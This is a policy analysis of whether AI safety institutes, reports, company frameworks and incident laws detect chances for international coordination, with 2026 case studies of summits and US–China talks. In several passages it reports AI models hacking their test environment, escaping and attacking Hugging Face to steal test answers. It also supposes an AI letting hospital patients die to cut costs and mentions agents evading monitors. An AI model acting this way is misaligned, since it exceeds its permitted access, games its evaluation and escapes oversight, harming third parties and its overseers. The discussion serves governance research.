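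As industry's main contact, the centre is well placed to hear that several companies want the same thing. But a window for coordination is hard to prove "demonstrable", because a test can show that a model writes working malware but not that a company's board would accept a delay. The centre also has to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation, so its staff may see a proposed international rule as something to resist. It does cooperate on technical matters. According to NIST, the network of national institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, has published a list of key practices for measuring AI.

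Findings about threats can also lead quickly to action. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted to assess its capabilities. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of their hacking abilities. The centre's published duties don't include a comparable step for when an evaluator finds that two companies would both welcome a delay.

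### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is meant for all governments, whereas each national institute answers to one. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the most cited researchers in the field. More than 100 experts contributed, and staff of the British institute form part of the secretariat. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The published list includes China but not the United States, which is a serious gap in a report that might help the two countries reach an agreement.

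The report covers "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most capable AI systems. The first edition, from January 2025, was broader and also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The chapter on risks is 52 pages long and the chapter on managing them is 50. The chapter on managing risks covers testing, company practices, technical safeguards and making society more resilient. None of the section headings concerns agreements between states.

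Bengio and colleagues also list seven key developments since the first edition. Three concern capabilities and adoption, and three concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the growing difficulty of testing models before release. Only the seventh is about coordination, and it is favourable. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of these voluntary practices into law.

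The writing team had full discretion over the content, but the report "does not make specific policy recommendations". The advisory panel gave only technical feedback and endorses no particular policy. Avoiding recommendations probably helps keep governments involved, since those that disagree about regulation can still accept a shared account of the evidence. It also means the writers can explain why competition makes companies less careful but cannot propose a treaty to address it.

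The report discusses timing in terms of what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. This dilemma concerns how much is known about the risks, but a government trying to time an agreement would also need to know whether its rivals are more willing to agree now than they will be in a year.

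Bengio has been much less reserved when speaking for himself. In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he made clear that he was speaking as a researcher, not as the report's chair, and said that an international agreement was in countries' "rational interest" because each wants the others to follow some rules. He compared this with the management of nuclear risks, and said that he becomes more optimistic about cooperation as evidence of AI's risks builds up. If he is right, a report confined to risks could still help create an opportunity for coordination.

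Bengio, the report's chair, clearly thinks about agreements, so the report's rules explain why it doesn't discuss them. However, "rational interest" is only part of what a window of opportunity requires. Under Larson's test, the governments must also prefer a particular deal to no deal, and Bengio did not describe such a deal or say when one might be available.

### From Bletchley to Delhi

These reports reach people who could negotiate mainly through the summits where ministers discuss AI. At the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments commissioned the international report. Britain also launched its institute there, as its contribution to a collaboration on safety testing that leaders and AI companies had just agreed on, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. So the best-known government warning institution began as part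 of an act of coordination. At Seoul in May 2024, companies and governments committed to developing risk thresholds and tests of dangerous capabilities.

The Paris AI summit in February 2025 broke with the pattern of earlier summits. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reports that the organisers moved the first edition of the international report to a side event, while President Emmanuel Macron promoted French AI companies. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit, dismissed existential risks as "science fiction". The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" and asked for more focus and urgency, given how fast the technology is moving.

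Paris is a doubtful example of a missed window in the strict sense. The warning institution had done its job, since the report was finished and the governments had it, but the willingness to coordinate was missing. The American vice president, JD Vance, attacked "hand-wringing about safety" in his speech, as Kraus (2025) recounts in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*. The British government instead said it had not signed because the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with national security. A stronger text might therefore have won over Britain, but would probably have pushed the United States further away.

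A binding agreement at Paris looks like a false window. A smaller step, such as reviewing what companies had done about their Seoul commitments, may have been possible because it would not have needed a new treaty. There is no public evidence that anyone tested how much support it had. Amodei, an informed observer, wanted more from the summit, but his remark doesn't show that the governments there would have agreed to it.

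Kraus also shows that the change began before Donald Trump returned to office. France had joined Germany and Italy in late 2023 to oppose European rules on general-purpose AI, partly to protect companies such as Mistral, and had started planning its summit before the American election. In June 2025 the G7 leaders issued a statement on AI that did not contain the word "safety". Someone monitoring only the risks would have had little reason to follow these political changes, although they determined what governments would sign.

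The G7 statement did contain plenty about opportunity, in the sense of economic growth. Because the word is ambiguous, a minister who tells a safety institute to "look for opportunities" may get a report on AI in hospitals instead of one on chances to reach agreements. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI published a preliminary assessment of "Opportunities, Risks and Impacts" in July 2026, but the title alone doesn't show whether it covers such chances.

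Some cooperation continued after the mood changed. Kraus lists joint testing by several institutes, a memorandum between the British and Canadian institutes, and the first dialogue on AI between Britain and China, but considers them exceptions.

The link between the report and the summits was partly restored at Delhi in February 2026. Bengio and colleagues published the second edition about two weeks before the summit, and Britain's AI minister wrote in a foreword that the summit would showcase it. Its findings informed the summit's discussions, according to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*. Bengio had told Transformer that he expected no treaties but thought such meetings helped informal coordination.

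At the Delhi summit, AI Safety Connect, a group that holds meetings at each AI summit and at the UN General Assembly, ran a session directly about coordination on 20 February with ministers from Singapore and Malaysia. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises the discussion. Mathias Cormann, head of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), wanted governments to build up shared incident reporting, which might grow into an international response centre. Gobind Singh Deo, the Malaysian minister, warned that standards have no effect without an agency to enforce them. The participants were looking for feasible agreements, which is much of what an opportunity analyst would do, but they did so through a summit network rather than an institute's regular reporting.

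### Companies, evaluators and incident reports

Company safety frameworks start from the abilities of a single model. Mengesha credits them with firm commitments, named decision-makers and required documents. But they treat each hazard separately. In Mengesha's account, they have no explicit triggers for mixed cases, such as a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems, or a model that escapes but cannot improve itself.

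Companies' safety commitments also depend very little on what other companies do. Mengesha discusses one exception, Anthropic's note that it could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them. This makes competitive sense, since one company's restraint achieves less when a rival has already released something equally dangerous. But it lets a rival's behaviour loosen a company's commitments, whereas a promise to wait if a rival agrees to wait would tighten them.

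In the invented case of Alder and Birch, each company would have learned from a capability test that its own model was dangerous, but not that the other company was willing to delay its launch.

Independent evaluators also mostly begin with a model or an incident. METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in August 2026, and in November it published an assessment of the pace of AI research at Anthropic. The British institute cites the August incident as evidence that AI systems do not always behave as their developers intend. METR's work could help negotiators, because companies are more likely to accept limits that a trusted outsider can check, but evaluating models and incidents is different from looking for companies willing to accept limits.

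Incident-reporting laws are the clearest example of a warning system that covers only bad news. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours, starting in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Neither deadline applies when a developer learns that a competitor would accept a joint standard. Public databases also focus on bad news. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites one that lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, with 211 of them (57%) attributed to malicious actors.

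It makes sense for reporting laws to cover incidents rather than windows of opportunity for coordination. An incident has a date, a victim and usually a responsible company, so a law can require someone to report it. A window has none of these, so a legal duty to report one would be nearly impossible to enforce. Such a duty might also force companies to disclose their negotiating positions, which could ruin the opportunity.

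Reports of harm don't automatically produce coordination either. In December 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began generating thousands of sexualised images an hour of real people, including minors, without their consent. Malaysia and Indonesia banned it, Britain and France investigated, and the European Commission ordered the company to keep its documents. xAI then blocked the images only where they were illegal. Just Security attributes the lack of coordination to missing infrastructure rather than missing political will, and proposes that the national institutes, including China's, exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours. Political will may also be lacking, since governments that all disapprove of something may still want different laws against it. But the proposal is a concrete example of how an existing network could do more than measure risk.

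### A registry of plans

Mengesha's public registry of plans is the most detailed proposal for changing what the frameworks cover. It would work roughly as follows:

1. An independent panel with changing membership writes a set of scenarios.
2. Each organisation files a plan that states what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it has set aside.
3. A public authority compares the plans and looks for gaps, conflicts and chances to coordinate.
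4. The organisations practise together, and the panel revises the scenarios after exercises and real incidents.

The third step could reveal windows, although Mengesha designed the registry mainly for crises. If Alder and Birch each filed a plan to delay a launch provided the other did, the authority would see that the conditions matched. Neither company would have to approach its competitor first. Some filings would stay confidential, which should make companies more willing to file honestly.

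Companies have reasons not to take part. Vague plans give them more freedom and a better bargaining position with regulators. They could also file impressive promises that they don't intend to keep. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with easier access to government contracts or public computing power, and requiring bonds that a company would lose if it failed to act. Suppose breaking a promise to delay would earn a company *g*, and the authority would detect the breach with probability *q*. A bond of *B* deters the company if

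*qB* > *g*.

If an early launch is worth $40 million and the chance of detection is 80%, the bond has to be more than $50 million. Launching first could be worth far more to a leading AI company, so bonds might work better for modest promises than for long delays.

Mengesha draws on other fields where people arranged coordination in advance. The International Health Regulations set deadlines for countries to report disease outbreaks, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so officials don't have to argue about terms during an emergency. AI lacks such neat categories. Mengesha considers a global system unrealistic at present and recommends starting within one country, between two allies or among a few companies, with compatible procedures that others could adopt.

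The proposal's weak point is that the parties most important to an agreement may be the least willing to file. Mengesha answers that partial participation still reduces uncertainty among those who file. That is plausible for a group of companies in one country, but partial participation would help much less if the main obstacle to a delay were a competitor abroad.

### The documents compared

| Document or system | What its mandate names | What leads to a report | Favourable developments | Who receives it |
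|---|---|---|---|---|
| British institute's mission (AI Security Institute) | Risks from advanced AI | Tests and research | Partnerships, once agreed | Governments, developers, the public |
| Trends report, 2025 (UK government) | Capabilities and safeguards | Two years of test results | Yes, stronger safeguards | Decision-makers, the public |
| Monitoring report, 2026 (Taylor and colleagues) | Ability to catch misbehaving agents | Tests before release | Main finding is a decline | The public |
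| American centre's mandate (SSTI) | Security risks, standards, foreign regulation | Voluntary tests of models | Voluntary standards and testing agreements | US government, industry |
| International report, 2026 (Bengio and colleagues) | Emerging risks | A regular edition, before a summit | One of seven key developments | Policymakers, researchers, the public |
| Company safety frameworks (Mengesha) | Dangerous capabilities | A model nears or crosses a threshold | No trigger for a rival's restraint | Mainly the company's own leaders |
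| State incident laws | Critical safety incidents | An incident | None required | State authorities |

Five of the seven institutions in the table have mandates wholly or mainly about danger. Several of the seven also report good news, but it concerns safeguards that already work or agreements that already exist. None has a stated duty to report that an agreement has become possible.

This supports the second premise fairly strongly as far as formal duties go, but it is weaker evidence about what staff notice or pass on in private. The monitoring report and the international report also provide information that negotiators would need, though neither was written to start a negotiation.

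### What forecasters ask

Forecasters have more freedom than a government institute because they can choose any question with a checkable answer. Their questions fall roughly into three groups: what AI will be able to do, what harm it will cause, and what people will agree to do about it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives one example of the mix of forecasts that treaty designers use. It cites at least four estimates of harm, including a survey in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at everything. On capabilities, it cites median dates between 2028 and 2033 for when AI research will be automated. On agreement, it makes two rough estimates of its own. A pause by the United States alone might gain about six months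 before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries that nobody else joined might last a couple of years. It gives no probability that the two governments would sign any agreement.

The international report has a similar emphasis. Bengio and colleagues added scenarios and forecasts based on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. The main scenarios to 2030 describe whether AI progress slows, continues at its present rate or speeds up dramatically. They do not distinguish between futures in which governments cooperate and futures in which they do not.

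Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on computing power and AI models, mostly supplies facts about capability. Such facts can help make an agreement acceptable, even if they look like ordinary tracking of the AI race. For example, Finke uses Epoch's data to decide how much notice a country should have to give before leaving a treaty that limits AI training. The fastest construction of a leading data centre took about four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice. The other members could then respond before a country outside the treaty overtook them.

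At least one forecasting group has moved towards describing a course of action. Hiscott and colleagues report that the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. The title suggests that the scenario is a plan as well as a prediction.

Forecasters on a platform such as Metaculus can predict whether the United States and China will sign a treaty as easily as they can predict the release of a new model. But a minister can't learn from a simple forecast of whether the two countries will sign how much a serious proposal would raise the chance.

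Forecasters can estimate the chance of agreement if Washington proposes a limit, but the estimate can mislead readers about the proposal's effect. Washington is most likely to propose a limit after Beijing has hinted that it would accept one, so a forecast of 40% might be mainly due to the hint, and the proposal itself might add little. To isolate the proposal's effect, forecasters would have to compare cases where Beijing had given the same signals and the only difference was whether Washington made a proposal. This is much harder to judge than whether a model will pass a test by a certain date, which may be one reason to prefer questions about capability.

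### People who already prepare agreements

Outside the official institutes, a fair number of people work on agreements. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known mainly for warning that superintelligence could cause human extinction, have drafted the text of a treaty. If the institute counts as a warning institution, it is a clear exception to the second premise.

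Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model. They measure this in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training would be illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²² FLOP, they could train freely.

The upper limit is strict enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about four times as much computation. Inspectors would track AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site. That many H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. The coalition would also restrict research that could make AI more powerful without more computation.

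Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their draft does not exist. They wrote it so that measures would be ready "when world leaders are mobilized", which is almost exactly what Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs do. They also explain that the window could close, because the longer governments wait, the more likely it is that chips will spread, supply chains will loosen and better algorithms will make small training runs dangerous. Readers can't tell from the draft when leaders have become willing. That could take a long time, given the drawbacks Scher and colleagues acknowledge, including the loss of America's lead and the risk of leaking secrets through inspections.

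Finke studies the narrower question of how such an agreement should end. The answer could determine whether a window of opportunity exists, because a government might accept a five-year limit but refuse a permanent one. Finke examined eight comparable agreements, including the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the Washington Naval Treaty, and found that none contains specific conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. Most of their exit provisions deal with countries that want to leave.

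Good exit conditions are difficult to write. A fixed date is easy to verify, but AI might still be unsafe on that date, and companies could spend the waiting period preparing to race. A condition based on progress in safety research would follow the risk more closely, but governments might disagree about whether researchers had met it. Finke therefore recommends a first phase of five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the members could not agree on those conditions by the end of that phase, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances.

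Other groups look for common ground between China and the West. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from both to write joint statements. Concordia AI, based in Beijing, follows Chinese policy on AI safety and explains it to foreign readers, so it can notice changes on one side that the other might miss. It also contributes to the warning literature, and one of its staff helped write the international report. In July 2026, Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published the second version of a risk management framework. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites this framework alongside the Singapore Consensus, a shared list of priorities for safety research.

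The second premise fits official institutes, company frameworks and incident laws well, but not the AI safety field as a whole, because some groups in the field work on agreements. Their work also weakens the third premise, that nobody else reports windows of opportunity. Treaty drafters develop solutions, and the dialogues show what scientists would accept. However, neither the drafters nor the scientists have a government evaluator's confidential access to companies, and the scientists cannot commit their governments.

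Finke suggests searching more directly with an inexpensive survey that asks AI experts in the United States and China which risks they believe in and which remedies look most promising. He expects many contradictory answers and no clear majority at present, but thinks the survey could also uncover "unexpected commonalities".

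## Whether windows open only after a disaster

Finke's survey could find common ground at any time, but many people who work on AI policy think governments will accept limits only after AI has caused a disaster, or at least a serious scare. If they are right, the complaint about warning institutions is much weaker, because an institute that watched closely for harm would also be watching for the only events that open windows for coordination.

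### Why governments might need a crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for this view in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for the British policy institute Chatham House. They argue that experts saw the dangers well enough, but the main players do not want to coordinate, and better-designed summits would not change that. The United States sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspections that would show outsiders its confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Smaller powers care more about getting access to the technology than about restraining it.

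A crisis might open a window for coordination. Leaders would have less time to deliberate, opponents would find it harder to veto an agreement, and inaction would start to look worse than coordination. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, states agreed on binding safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Basel III rules on bank capital and a new Financial Stability Board.

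However, the size of a disaster is a poor predictor of the response to it. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally, because no institution had the jurisdiction or a prepared procedure. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts, but it also led to few lasting international arrangements. Governments disputed where the virus came from and blamed one another. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if it hurts all the major powers about equally, its cause is clear, suitable institutions already exist and somebody has the authority to act fast.

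These cases show that crises can open windows, but not that windows seldom open otherwise, because Wilkinson and colleagues picked the cases by looking for crises. A test of the stronger claim would start from a list of agreements and check what came before each one. One of their own examples is evidence against that claim. A US-led draft for phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerant gases, was ready years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016, but they had been waiting for political alignment, not a disaster. Similarly, the naval powers met in Washington in 1921 mainly because their arms race had become too expensive.

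### What people prepare

Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "explicitly second-best". They want diplomats to draft treaties now, because leaders in a crisis cannot negotiate them from scratch. The diplomats would first settle the scope, main obligations and technical language, and leave the hardest arguments about enforcement and sovereignty for later. They would write the rest in modules, so governments could pick the parts that fitted the crisis.

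Safety institutes would get formal, funded crisis roles in addition to their advisory work. Their international network could host rapid-response teams that diagnose an incident, and the institutes could help establish publicly who or what caused it. Governments would also define in advance when officials could demand data from companies or restrict their operations, subject to court review. All these duties begin with an incident, so an institute that took them on would still have no duty to notice windows that open in other ways.

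American history supports the advice to draft early. gabsherm recounts in *The Pre-Positioning Problem* that the bank rescue of 2008 grew largely out of a three-page proposal the Treasury had written months before. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission published more than 80 recommendations nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public in 2020, and Congress drew heavily on them for a law on reporting cyber incidents. After September 11, 2001, surveillance proposals that had lacked political support became the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks. A ready text therefore has a large advantage, whether or not it is good policy. In all three cases the text came from people with connections inside government, so a draft that an outside group publishes on its website may have much less influence.

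AI safety advocates have circulated more practical plans. Under one, readers would work out which kinds of warning shot are likely and how the public would react to each, then build ways to detect them, such as incident reporting and whistleblower channels. The safety institutes would publish a joint summary every six months so that people don't become desensitized to alarming test results released a few at a time. The plan also covers the first 72 hours, week and month after an incident, including who drafts the public explanation and who briefs policymakers, because people tend to keep believing the first plausible account of a crisis.

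Under another plan, each organisation prepares for its own "February 2020", the point at which AI suddenly becomes the most important issue in politics. It picks the one to three crises it considers most likely, lists specific tasks for each, and updates the lists twice a year. It then works out what it would wish it had already done by that point, such as getting to know the staff of the relevant congressional committees.

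Most of this preparation would be just as useful if a window opened without a disaster. A drafted treaty or a well-informed committee staffer is also valuable when a new president takes office. The detection systems are more specialised, since incident reports and whistleblowers would rarely reveal that a rival government had changed its mind.

### Why a disaster might not help

Some campaigners reply that a disaster won't improve AI policy unless they have persuaded people beforehand. Suppose an AI system running intensive-care equipment in many hospitals decides that letting patients die would reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have settled on an explanation or lost interest. On this view, an incident changes the minds only of people who already understand what it would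 mean, and campaigners would need to do the same explaining even if no incident occurred.

A related objection is that "warning shot" is an interpretation of an event, and people can draw opposite conclusions from the same event. If an AI system tries and fails to deceive its operators, one observer can see a narrow escape while another sees proof that the danger was exaggerated.

Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, adds several ways in which the hope could fail:

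- Safeguards may stop casual misuse but not a determined, well-resourced group, so the first visible harm could be enormous.
- Near misses seldom make national headlines, and job losses may build up too slowly to cause a shock.
- People may not learn that AI was involved until the window has closed. After a cyberattack, officials deal first with the failed systems and only much later ask how the attackers became so capable. With COVID-19, serious discussion of a possible laboratory leak began years after the pandemic had killed millions.
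- The shock may concern the wrong problem. A deepfake scandal could lead to rules for social media platforms, and a wave of unemployment would bring in unions and employers, not specialists in advanced AI.
- The first shock may count most, because by the second one politicians have already taken sides.

Leicht compares this to the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France hurried to build in the 1930s. The French understood that Germany was a threat, but they prepared for the previous war, and the German army went around the line in 1940. Leicht advises getting better at quickly identifying AI's part in a disaster, and forming alliances with groups that care about other harms. Leicht also warns that people trying to shape AI's slower effects might never get a better window than today's.

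Some invented numbers show how much depends on these objections. Suppose a proposal has a 10% chance of success today and would have a 40% chance in the aftermath of a suitable disaster. For the second chance to arise, a disaster has to happen while there is still time to act, people have to recognise AI's role before attention moves on, and the disaster has to point to the right problem. If each of these has probability *q*, given the ones before it, the chance of succeeding by waiting is

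0.4 × *q*³.

With *q* at 50%, this is 5%, half the chance of succeeding today. Waiting is better only if *q* is above about 63%. Advocates can often try both now and later, which would give them a combined chance of about 14.5% if the two attempts were independent. They have to choose only when an early failure would spoil a later attempt, for example because politicians remember their earlier warnings as false alarms.

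Some campaigners also think it callous to hope for a warning shot, since their job is to prevent disasters. Others answer that one can hope for a window without hoping for harm, because a window is any moment when policymakers and the public are unusually attentive, whatever the reason. Anyone looking for such moments has reason to follow elections, summits and electricity prices, as well as the incident reports that people waiting for a warning shot will mostly read.

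### The test of July 2026

An incident in July 2026 tested some of these arguments. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the models hacked the infrastructure around the test, escaped and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that the models were trying to steal the answers to the test. The breach was serious but did limited immediate damage.

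People recognised AI's role much sooner than Leicht's argument suggests. Hugging Face announced an unusually automated attack on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its own models were responsible. But OpenAI was in a position to know this and chose to disclose it, whereas a criminal group would have kept quiet. The fuller explanation took longer. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the episode mainly as a security issue, and only later as a case of models resorting to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks.

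Legislators moved quickly at first. By 23 July a Democrat and a Republican in the House had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to the office of one of them, Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow down, suspend or shut down dangerous models. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, a bipartisan group of six proposed compulsory security audits, according to a report on Lieu's website.

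The Senate was slower. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found three Senate proposals and no timetable for any of them, and President Trump still opposed regulation (Roll Call, 2026, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*).

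On 16 September, eight weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) called the window before the November elections "essentially shut". Senator John Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to advance a bill requiring companies to control a kill switch. A single objection can stop such a request, and the Senate blocked the bill, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill* (2026). By the end of September, talks between the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee and a leading Democrat had also stalled (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold, 2026).

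The incident attracted attention and led to draft laws, but it did not weaken the vetoes. This supports Leicht's point about near misses. It is only weak evidence against the Chatham House argument, because Wilkinson and colleagues have in mind a shared disaster, and the harm here was small and fell mainly on one company.

The elections closed the window only temporarily. In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which it calls "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Nobody knows how much of that shift the July incident caused.

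Experts also drew opposite lessons from the breach. Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to analyse the attack, because the safeguards on leading American models blocked legitimate defensive work. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that defenders need open models without such restrictions. Robert Trager, a researcher on AI governance at Oxford, told Kahn and Forlini that governments were more likely to restrict open models. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) argued that self-serving hype about the breach was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. Leicht's worry about the wrong kind of attention looks well founded in this case.

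### Six ways a window can open

American policy had started to change three months before the incident. In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model so good at hacking that it alarmed national security officials and financial regulators, although it had not caused a disaster. Kahn and Forlini report that in early June Trump signed an order that invited companies to give the government access to new models 30 days before release but ruled out compulsory licences. So a *capability surprise*, in which a model turns out to be much more powerful than officials expected, can open a window without any harm.

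Harm and capability surprises are two of at least six causes:

| What opens the window | What a watcher would monitor | Would an incident tracker notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Incidents, AI's part in them, whether governments see a shared danger | Yes, if investigators identify AI in time |
| A leaders' meeting | Dates, agendas, draft statements | No |
| A change of government | Elections, appointments, new leaders' early speeches | No |
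| A capability surprise | Test results, and what officials had expected | Only if it leads to an incident |
| A shared cost | Budgets, electricity prices, companies' spending | No |
| A new means of verification | Research, field trials, features of new chips | No |

An incident tracker would reliably detect only the windows that harm opens. To that extent, expecting windows to follow disasters is threat-centred, because it directs people to the evidence that warning institutions already collect. But nobody has counted how often each cause opens a window. If harm opens most of the windows that matter, people with this expectation will miss few of them. Causes may also combine, as when a leaders' meeting happens to follow an accident.

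A leaders' meeting has a known date, and officials want something to announce. At Bletchley Park in 2023, this helped to produce the international report on AI safety. But a meeting can take place without a window for coordination, as in Paris in 2025, so anyone watching for windows would also need to know what each government was willing to sign, as in the US–China talks of 2026.

A change of government can open or close a window. Gorbachev's rise made arms cuts possible, but the Trump administration rescinded a 2023 order that had required leading AI companies to share safety test results with the government. Election dates are usually known in advance, so an institute could prepare a different proposal for each likely winner.

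Safety institutes are best placed to spot capability surprises because they often test models before release and may learn of a surprise before ministers do. The reaction to Mythos also led to some coordination, though on a small scale. After Amazon found a way round the safeguards on Fable, the public version of Mythos, the government put export controls on both models. It lifted them two weeks later, once Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards and agreed to help build a shared scale for grading how severe jailbreaks are. An institute that reported only the hacking ability would have missed the chance to suggest such a scale earlier.

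Shared costs can prompt politicians to act when catastrophic risks do not. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the elections, as of late September 2026, was a relatively toothless one on consumers' electricity bills. This partly answers Leicht's point about slow economic effects, because a gradual rise in bills can still reach the political agenda. However, a law on electricity prices would do little about dangerous models. Anyone watching for windows would need to ask whether the cost gave governments a reason to restrain AI development itself, as the cost of battleships gave them a reason to limit naval construction in 1921.

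A new verification method could remove a specific objection to an agreement. If inspectors could check how China was using its AI chips without seeing model weights, China would lose one of its main reasons for refusing inspections. Engineers working on such methods would probably know first, and diplomats might take years to hear of it. Technical change can also close this kind of window, and may be closing the one for agreements that rely on being able to read AI agents' reasoning. An incident tracker would record nothing until an agent had evaded its monitors and done damage.

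## The windows of 2026: US–China talks and calls to slow AI

Several of these causes coincided in 2026. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November, new models surprised officials, and AI companies admitted that their systems had hacked outsiders. By September, the heads of two leading companies were saying that development should slow down. Warning institutions therefore had many windows for coordination this year that they could have overlooked. For now, any judgment of whether they did must rely on what governments and companies announced and what other people wrote at the time.

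### From Beijing to Shenzhen

US and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next US administration. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published before the September summit, describes the Lima statement as still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

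Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. Analysts told Semafor that China was unlikely to agree to significant guardrails (*AI tensions loom over Trump-Xi meeting*). On 14 May Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two countries would establish a protocol on AI safety. He said they could talk because the United States was "in the lead" (CNBC, *U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). Five days later the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

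Few details followed. On 20 September, days before Xi's state visit to Washington, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Afterwards Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to the Associated Press report *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026). Chinese state media mentioned only talks on issues "relating to AI".

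The White House published the results of the summit late on Friday 25 September, and Beijing confirmed them the next day. The two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text still used the term AI.

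In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command of the technology, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about their differences. On 16 November, three days before the presidents' next meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also covered chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

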